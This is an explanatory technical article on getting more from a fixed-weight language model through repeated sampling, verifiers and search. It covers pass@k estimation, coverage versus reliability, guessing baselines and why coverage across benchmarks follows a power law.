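# Repeated sampling, search and verifiers applied to a fixed language model

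## What can be changed when the weights are fixed

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developers set by training. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. They usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data, for instance to turn the text predictor into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user.

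Someone running a model with fixed weights can still choose how many times to run it on a problem, how long its answers can be, and what other software to use to select an output. All of this uses inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. The simplest way to use it is repeated sampling, which means running the model many times on the same problem and then picking an answer. A verifier often picks the answer. It can be anything that accepts, rejects or scores an output without access to the correct answer. Search methods apply similar scoring earlier, to unfinished outputs.

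### Why two runs differ

Repeated sampling is useful because a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one, and averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The model and the drawing rule together define a probability distribution over complete outputs, and an attempt (or sample) is one draw from it.

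Temperature controls how varied the draws are. If token *i* has score ℓᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, that chance approaches 100%, and "temperature 0" usually means always choosing the top-scoring token. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tried various temperatures and chose 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred. Randomness mostly adds risk to a single guess, but with a hundred guesses it reduces the money wasted on identical ones.

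Even at temperature 0, which in theory makes every run identical, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because servers handle requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order gives slightly different sums, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Once the engineers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.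 Repeated sampling relies on deliberate variation from a temperature above 0, rather than on this accident of engineering.

Customers can no longer change the sampling temperature on some models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Customers can still send the same request many times, but they can't use temperature to control how much the responses vary.

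### Draw, check, submit

Suppose the problem is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It comes with two tests: the function should return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4]. We send the model the same request four times.

The first attempt sorts the list and takes the second number from the top. It correctly returns 2 on the first test, but returns 5 instead of 4 on the second. The second attempt has a typo and won't run. The third removes duplicates before sorting and passes both tests. The fourth deletes one copy of the largest number and returns the largest of what remains, so it also returns 5 on the second test. A short script runs all four programs on both tests and submits the third, the only one that passes both.

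The gain came from sampling four programs and having tests that could identify the correct one. The model itself did not improve, since it wrote a faulty program three times out of four and would probably do about as badly if sampled again. If the tests had included only the first list, three of the four programs would have passed, and a script choosing among those three at random would have submitted the correct one only a third of the time.

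In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure at scale, drawing each attempt independently from the same prompt at the same settings. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from software projects, one attempt is an entire session in which the model works as an agent, calling tools over many steps to look through the project's files and edit them. Many other problems come without tests, so a vote among the answers or a score from a second model has to replace the script.

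### Two ways to fail

The procedure can fail because none of the attempts is correct. It can also fail because one is correct and a different one gets submitted. That gives

P(success) = P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(a correct attempt is selected, given that at least one is correct)

This identity holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because a correct attempt can be selected only if one exists. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states it in this form for votes. Over a set of problems, the first factor becomes coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of research on allocating AI resources, calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy and argues for measuring it separately from coverage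 and from the accuracy of the final answer.

An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows why. A small model made 32 attempts at each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems published by Cobbe and colleagues. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, but at least one of the 32 was right for 77.2% of the questions. Submitting the most common answer gave 45.5% accuracy, which is about 59% of the questions where at least one attempt was right. Choosing attempts by whether they followed the requested format gave 21.3%, hardly better than choosing at random. Both methods chose from the same 32 attempts, so the second factor accounts for the whole difference between them.

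Drawing more attempts raises the first factor but does not directly raise the second. In the terms of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a useful candidate becomes more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. Published coverage figures can hide this, because on many benchmarks researchers compute them with an answer key, which a user with a new problem does not have. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats coverage as a measure of what a model could reach with a verifier that most deployed systems lack. It makes an exception for a few domains, such as programs with test suites and proofs that software can check. In those domains, the first factor comes much closer to determining success by itself.

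### Which changes leave the weights alone

In most cases, comparing the file of weights before and after shows whether a method changed the model or only how it was run. Independent attempts, votes and verifiers all leave the weights unchanged. So does tree search, which extends, scores and prunes partial solutions instead of waiting for whole ones. A new prompt or a web-search tool also leaves them unchanged, but a tool can bring in information the model never had.

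Fine-tuning and training at test time don't count as using a fixed model, because both change the weights. For example, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language, can generate many variants of a hard problem and continue training on them before it returns to the original. The network that finishes the proof then has different weights from the one that started, even though the training happens after the question arrives, like the extra computation in a longer run.

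A verifier can be used with or without changing the model's weights. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* used the same grading program both to pick among finished attempts, which leaves the weights fixed, and to supply the reward signal in training, which changes them.

A verifier may also have its own weights. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their training problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, with both models fixed, the first wrote 100 solutions and the one the second scored highest became the answer. It is fair to describe this as a gain without any change to the model that writes the solutions, as long as the compute used to train the second model is counted.

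The same paper shows that too much fine-tuning can make repeated sampling less effective. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the first model after two passes through the data. Further passes kept improving its single best guess, but the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its guesses became too similar.

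Reasoning models cause the most confusion here. DeepSeek-R1 learned to work through problems at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. This training changed its weights, so its success is not evidence that another model would do better just by writing more. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* rightly stresses this point. The released R1 is still a fixed model, though, and anyone can sample a hundred attempts from it. The s1 model combines both kinds of change. Its developers fine-tuned it on a curated set of worked reasoning, which changed the weights. They then added "budget forcing", which makes the model stop or keep thinking at a chosen number of tokens and changes only how it is run. Comparing s1 with its parent model therefore measures the combined effect of both changes, while comparing s1 at two token budgets isolates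 the effect of budget forcing.

### One longer attempt or more attempts

Longer reasoning and repeated sampling are both often called "test-time scaling", but Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, object to treating them as interchangeable. A model that reasons for longer within one attempt extends a single text, so it can recover from an early mistake only by identifying and correcting it later in that text. Separate attempts start afresh, so a mistake in one need not affect the others, but no attempt can use what was worked out in another. With enough hardware, a hundred attempts can also run in parallel, whereas a long chain of reasoning must be generated one token at a time.

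The two can also be combined. Many reasoning models now have a setting for how long to think, which Anthropic calls "effort". Hariri and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, drawing 80 attempts at each level on 186 competition mathematics problems. A second model scored every attempt without seeing the right answer, and the highest-scoring attempt counted as the submission.

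| Reasoning effort | Problems with a correct attempt among 80 | Problems where the selected attempt was correct | Selection, given a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 135 (72.6%) | 108 (58.1%) | 80% |
| Medium | 171 (91.9%) | 141 (75.8%) | 82% |
| High | 174 (93.5%) | 152 (81.7%) | 87% |

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* offers a way to divide such a gain between the two factors by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. Between low and medium effort, success rose by 17.7 percentage points, of which coverage accounts for 15.7. Between medium and high effort, it rose by another 5.9 points, of which selection accounts for 4.5. Longer reasoning first increased the number of problems with at least one correct attempt. Further reasoning seems to have mainly made correct attempts easier to pick out, perhaps because there were more of them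 among the 80. The second step is less certain because, with only 186 problems, the whole change in coverage there comes to three problems.

These figures also don't show whether high or low effort is better value, because eighty attempts at high effort cost far more than eighty at low effort. About 16% of the high-effort attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, and none of the low-effort ones did. A fair comparison would use the same budget for both, so low effort would get more attempts.

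### A short history

Game-playing programs have long relied on computation at the moment of decision. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of possible future positions before each move. An early demonstration for language models came in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues found that their trained verifier helped on word problems about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode applied mass sampling to competitive programming, where results kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. In 2024 Brown and colleagues systematically measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts, drawing up to 10,000 per problem across several mathematics and programming benchmarks and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite. By 2026 Hariri and colleagues had published about 1.4 million recorded attempts, so that other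 researchers can test new ways of selecting answers without generating any themselves.

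## Coverage: the chance that at least one attempt is right

For a single problem, coverage is a probability. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and because the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Coverage is the probability that this does not happen:

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 1%, it grows like this:

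| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 230 | 459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one correct attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 50% | 63% | 90% | 99% |

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, the first correct attempt comes after 100 tries on average, but there is still a 37% chance that 100 attempts are all wrong. Raising coverage from 63% to 99% takes another 359 attempts. When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, coverage depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by the number of attempts, *k*, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts for the same coverage.

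Success rates vary widely between problems, even for one model on one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, a 17% chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for one that undoes a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. By the formula, 99% coverage takes 2 attempts on the first problem, 25 on the second and 919 on the third.

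A benchmark's coverage is the average coverage of its problems. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula usually gives a much higher number, which *When More Sampling Hurts* describes as an upper bound rather than a prediction.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows *p* for a real problem, so researchers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way is to draw *k* attempts per problem and count the problems with at least one success. The result is noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues, who took the pass@k measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, drew more attempts than they needed: 200 per problem, to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100. If *n* is the number of attempts and *c* the number that are correct, their estimate for one problem is

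$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to choose *k* attempts from the *n*, and the top counts the ways to choose only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups of *k* that contain at least one correct attempt.

In the earlier example of the second-largest number in a list, the model wrote four programs and only the third was correct. Four programs make six pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the third program, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. One success in 200 attempts gives an estimated pass@100 of 50%, because half of all groups of 100 include the successful attempt.

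Putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing programs from the pool and putting each one back, so the same failure can count twice. For the four programs, this estimate is 1 − (3/4)², or 44%. Suppose the true success rate is 25%, so the true pass@2 is 43.75%. If the four-program experiment were repeated many times, the number of successes would vary, and this estimate would average 39.1%, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues would average exactly 43.75%. They found that the error doesn't fully disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

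Their estimator is right on average because any *k* of the *n* attempts are themselves *k* independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging over every possible group of *k* keeps that expected value and removes some of the noise.

The estimator cannot be used for *k* larger than *n*. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts per problem only partly determine coverage beyond *n*, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, suppose a model gets half the problems on a benchmark right with one attempt each. Its pass@2 is 75% if every problem has a 50% success rate, but 50% if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. A single attempt per problem cannot distinguish these cases. Any forecast of coverage at 10,000 attempts from a test with 100 therefore depends on an assumption about how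 difficulty is distributed across problems.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues later allowed many more attempts per problem, on five tasks. Two were sets of 128 word problems, one from GSM8K and one from the harder MATH, and an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key. The third task was to prove 130 formal statements in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The fourth was 140 programming-contest problems from CodeContests, which come with hidden tests, and the fifth was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 software issues and uses the projects' own tests.

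| Model | Task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The SWE-bench result attracted the most attention because the best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system using the stronger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That system had to submit one fix per issue, whereas the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of 250 fixes passed the tests that grade the benchmark.

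A high sampling temperature may also have made coverage appear to climb more steeply, because a single attempt does best at a low temperature. Brown and colleagues drew all 250 SWE-bench attempts at a temperature of 1.6, so DeepSeek could probably have scored higher than 15.9% with a single attempt.

A benchmark's average success rate can be a very poor guide to coverage. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of CodeContests problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. If every problem had matched the model's average success rate of 0.02% per attempt, it would have solved about 86%. Most of the problems must have been much harder for Gemma than the average suggests.

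The Pythia models, a family of small research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write every correct program. But a problem with a success rate of 0.03% would have only a 5% chance of going unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so Pythia's success rates were probably below 0.03% on nearly all of these problems. They may have been exactly zero on some, because Brown and colleagues used a setting called top-p for CodeContests, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. The model can never write a correct program that needs a discarded token.

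### Newer models

These models are now very old. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) has comparable curves on 290 research-level mathematics problems for two later systems, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and ChatGPT Agent, which could also search the web.

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
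| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | – |

Coverage still rose well above the single-run score, but by less with each doubling of the number of runs. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

This is weaker evidence of a hard limit than it looks. Epoch AI itself gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. Its success rate is then 1 in 1,024, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With 132 attempts, the number made on each of the ten problems, it would have a 12% chance. If all ten had this success rate, the chance of no successes at all would still be more than one in four.

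Faulty problems may explain some of the levelling off, since an attempt can match a wrong answer key only by mistake, however many attempts are made. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark. In the three tiers used for these curves, the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026).

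Better models also exceeded the supposed limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of the same tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections rule out an exact comparison, but they probably don't explain the 41-point gap between that score and GPT-5's result over 32 runs. A flattening coverage curve is therefore evidence about one model with one set of tools, and only weak evidence about the problems.

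Using a different system can also raise coverage more than running the same one again. Epoch AI's runs of all models together solved 165 of the 290 problems. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved, whereas the 16 ChatGPT Agent runs solved 14, probably because of web search. Two runs of one model can still complement each other. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the benchmark's hardest tier, and eight different problems in total. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later test on that tier, in which GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro matched this in its main evaluation.

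Repeated sampling also improves coverage in small current models on a very different task. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. At least one of eight sampled locations was correct 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's single answer at temperature 0. When the single answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, often only one or two of the eight samples were right.

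### Guessing also raises coverage

A student who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right with one guess and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. Listing all four options guarantees a correct answer. Coverage is therefore a useful measure only on benchmarks where random guessing would give low coverage, and not every benchmark used to study repeated sampling meets this condition.

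Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this on the same 128 MATH problems, using the attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded. Their guesser ignores the question. It ranks the answers in MATH's training set by frequency and submits the top *k* to every problem. With 1,000 guesses, it includes the right answer for 73% of the test problems. Pythia-160M reached only 57% coverage with ten times as many attempts, and all the other Pythia models also fell below the guesser.

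Yona and colleagues suggest rescaling coverage so that guessing scores zero and a perfect result scores one:

$$\text{normalized coverage} = \frac{\text{model's coverage} - \text{guesser's coverage}}{1 - \text{guesser's coverage}}$$

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 attempts. Its normalized coverage is 24/27, or 89%, so guessing does not explain its success. But when Yona and colleagues replaced 990 of the model's 1,000 answers with guesses from the list of common answers, coverage was still 91%. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other things, guessing alone had higher coverage than the models they tested once *k* was large enough.

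They suspect that models either know an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. The results for Llama don't quite support that, since the last 990 attempts covered 6 percentage points more than the guesses that replaced them. The comparison is also somewhat generous to guessing, because the guesser never repeats an answer, while a model sampled 1,000 times repeats many of its answers. Pushing the model towards more varied answers might widen its lead over guessing.

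The problem mostly disappears when correct answers are long or unusual. Trying a list of common answers won't produce a working program or a formal proof. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so Epoch AI could treat the chance of a lucky guess as roughly zero. This may also help explain why Pythia did so well on MATH but solved no problems on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. That is plausible, but CodeContests also rules out the lucky guesses that counted as successes on MATH.

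### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one problem, Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle towards each other until they meet. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of his speed, so he covers 1.6 times the distance, and Mike must have ridden 5 miles. Pythia's solution used 10 miles as Josh's distance without explanation, then went from the equation 10 = 4*x* to *x* = 5. It counted as correct because the final answer matched the answer key.

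Stronger models do much better. Brown and colleagues checked 105 GSM8K solutions by hand, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with final answers that matched the answer key. They read three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how often the model got them right.

| Model's success rate on the problem | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
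| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 96 solutions were sound and 6 were not. The first row matters most, because repeated sampling increases coverage mainly by finding rare successes, which are the most likely to be flukes. In that row, 11 of 12 solutions were sound, leaving out the faulty problem. This is encouraging, but it comes from only four problems in an easy collection, and the Pythia result shows that it doesn't carry over to weak models on harder problems.

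The remaining 3 solutions all belonged to one problem with a wrong answer key. A man loses $5 on a horse race, wins $11 on the next and loses 1.5 times that on the third. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the key listed $3 because whoever wrote it had multiplied 1.5 by 10 instead of 11. Llama-3-8B occasionally made a mistake that led to $3, and so received credit. The larger Llama-3-70B never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts. This problem was the only one of the 128 that the larger model was counted as failing, and it kept the model's measured coverage below 100%.

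### Coverage is not reliability

Coverage asks for one success in *k* attempts. Reliability asks for success in all of them, which has probability *p*ᵏ for a single problem and often goes by the name pass^k. More attempts raise the first and lower the second:

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one of 4 correct | All 4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
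| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.01% |

Which one matters depends on what happens to the failures. If a proof checker discards every wrong attempt, one success in 100 attempts is as good as 100 successes, except for the computation spent on the failures. If a company sends each answer straight to a customer, every failure reaches someone. The coverage formula then gives the chance of at least one wrong answer in a day, which is 63% with 1,000 customers if one answer in a thousand is wrong on average.

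Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both coverage and consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% on the paper's version of coverage, which was calculated for the groups. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

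Coverage barely distinguished the models here. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the consistency score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The consistency test is stricter than *p*ᵏ for one question, because a model can also fail it by always getting one variant wrong.

The gap is probably larger on this benchmark than it would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also dropped questions on which all five were already consistent.

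## Why coverage rises slowly across many problems

On a single problem, repeated sampling pays off quickly. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially: if 100 attempts leave a 10% chance of failure, 200 leave 1% and 300 leave 0.1%. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that many of their coverage curves roughly follow

$$\text{coverage}(k) \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

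where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that they fitted separately for each model and benchmark. Taking logarithms and flipping the signs gives

$$-\ln \text{coverage}(k) \approx A\,k^{-\beta}, \qquad A = -a,\quad \beta = -b$$

When coverage is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. At 95% coverage, it is 0.051 and the unsolved share is 0.050. The unsolved share therefore falls as a power of *k*, not exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) described and explained this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On the 128 MATH problems, their fitted β was 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.37 for the largest.

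Coverage rises slowly at these rates. With β = 0.3, ten times as many attempts almost exactly halve the unsolved share (a factor of 10^(−0.3)). Raising coverage from 90% to 99% takes more than 2,000 times as many attempts, whereas on a single problem it takes twice as many. At lower coverage, the halving applies to −ln coverage rather than the unsolved share, so ten times as many attempts raise coverage from 50% to 71%, not 75%.

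### Hard problems set the pace

On a hypothetical benchmark, a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 1 in 10 for half of the problems, 1 in 100 for a quarter, 1 in 1,000 for an eighth, and so on.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved share | 94.7% | 64.9% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| Unsolved share if every problem had the average success rate | 94.7% | 58.2% | 0.4% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

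With 100 attempts, the model solves nearly all of the first group and 63% of the second, but only about a tenth of the third. With 1,000, it solves nearly all of the second group and 63% of the third. The chance of failing every attempt at a given problem still falls exponentially, but each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, which contains half of the remaining problems. The result is a power law with β = 0.3.

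Real benchmarks show the same effect. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. Coverage calculated from the measured success rate on each problem is 61%, mostly because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If it never solved those 44 and had the same success rate on each of the other 84, with the overall average still 27%, coverage would be 65%.

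The model eventually answers most of the 44 problems correctly, since its coverage reaches 98%, but its success rates on them are very small. Some of those rare successes may be lucky guesses, given how well Yona and colleagues did on MATH by submitting common answers.

Calculating coverage from the average success rate overstates it, because high success rates on easy problems don't make up for low rates on hard ones. With ten attempts, raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 10% adds 65 percentage points to its coverage, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds almost nothing.

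### From exponentials to a power law

The general argument replaces the groups with a smooth distribution. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of success rates, so that *f*(*p*) d*p* is the share of problems with a success rate between *p* and *p* + d*p*. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is

$$F(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

Suppose that near zero the density is about *C* *p*ᵝ⁻¹, where *C* is a constant. The share of problems with a success rate below a small *x* is then about (*C*/β)*x*ᵝ. For β = 0.3, dividing *x* by ten halves that share, as in the invented benchmark. The derivation below follows Schaeffer and colleagues but uses a slightly different cut-off.

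First, discard the problems that are easy enough to be solved by now. Since (1 − *p*)ᵏ is at most e^(−*kp*), all problems with *p* above (ln *k*)²/*k* together contribute at most e^(−(ln *k*)²) to the failures. This shrinks faster than any power of *k*, so only smaller values of *p* matter. For those, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is very close to e^(−*kp*) when *k* is large, and *f*(*p*) is close to *C* *p*ᵝ⁻¹:

$$F(k) \approx C\int_0^{(\ln k)^2/k} p^{\beta-1} e^{-kp}\,dp$$

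Now substitute *u* = *kp*. Then *p* = *u*/*k* and d*p* = d*u*/*k*, which brings a factor of *k*⁻ᵝ outside the integral:

$$F(k) \approx C\,k^{-\beta}\int_0^{(\ln k)^2} u^{\beta-1} e^{-u}\,du$$

As *k* grows, the remaining integral approaches a constant, Γ(β), the value of the gamma function at β. It is about 2.99 for β = 0.3. Therefore

$$F(k) \approx C\,\Gamma(\beta)\,k^{-\beta}$$

Coverage is 1 − *F*(*k*), and −ln(1 − *F*) is approximately *F* when *F* is small, so −ln coverage follows the same power law.

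Schaeffer and colleagues state the result in both directions. Below, "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

- **From difficulty to coverage.** If *f*(*p*) = *C* *p*ᵝ⁻¹ near zero, apart from an error of a higher power of *p*, with *C* and β positive, then −ln coverage(*k*) ~ *C* Γ(β) *k*⁻ᵝ for large *k*.
- **From coverage to difficulty.** If −ln coverage(*k*) ~ *A* *k*⁻ᵝ for large *k*, no group of problems has a success rate of exactly zero, and the density is well behaved near zero, then *f*(*p*) ~ (*A*/Γ(β)) *p*ᵝ⁻¹ as *p* approaches zero.

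The second direction means that when attempts are independent and the distribution of difficulty is smooth enough, coverage can follow a lasting power law only with this particular concentration of very hard problems.

The exponent β also determines the average chance that one more attempt succeeds, which is about β/*k* for problems still unsolved after *k* attempts. With β = 0.3, that is 0.3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000. The average falls because the easier problems get solved and leave the group, while the model's chance of solving each remaining problem stays the same.

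### Where the law breaks down

The power law holds only if some problems have success rates arbitrarily close to zero. If no problem on a benchmark had a success rate below 5%, the unsolved share after 100 attempts would be at most 0.6%, and it would keep falling exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues work through several such cases, including one where all problems are equally hard and one where success rates are spread evenly above a positive minimum. If success rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unsolved share after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), a power law with an exponent of 1.

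A benchmark has a finite number of problems, so one of the problems the model can solve has the lowest success rate. Once *k* is much larger than the reciprocal of that rate, the expected number of solvable problems still unsolved falls exponentially with *k*. A power law on 128 problems is therefore an approximation over a range of *k*, and at the largest values in that range it depends on only a few problems.

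Problems that the model can never solve cause the opposite deviation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the success rate is 30% on half of the problems and zero on the rest. Coverage reaches 48.6% after ten attempts and cannot exceed 50%. Since −ln coverage approaches 0.69 instead of zero, a power law that falls to zero cannot fit the curve at large numbers of attempts.

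The local exponent, measured between neighbouring points on a curve, can show this kind of levelling off. It would stay constant under a pure power law, but in Epoch AI's GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath it falls from about 0.24 between one and two runs to about 0.04 between 16 and 32. The unsolved problems may still have been very hard for GPT-5 rather than impossible.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks contain the mixture of hard problems that produces a power law. One is that benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and the other is that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. Either way, β describes a model on a particular benchmark, so a different choice of problems could change β even if the model stayed the same.

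### A rival explanation: correlated attempts

An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), proposes two models of the same curves. One also assumes that problems differ in difficulty, and draws each problem's failure probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the resulting coverage by a maximum value to allow for problems that stay unsolved. For large *k*, its failures again follow a power law.

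The alternative model gives every problem the same failure probability *q* but makes successive attempts less and less independent:

$$\text{coverage}(k) = M\left(1 - q^{\,k_{\text{eff}}}\right), \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} i^{-\kappa}$$

Here *M* is the maximum coverage, *k*_eff is the effective number of independent attempts, and κ controls how quickly new attempts lose their value. If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 1, 100 attempts count as 5.2 independent attempts and 10,000 count as 9.8. *k*_eff then grows like ln *k*, and because *q*^(ln *k*) = *k*^(ln *q*), the model also produces a power law.

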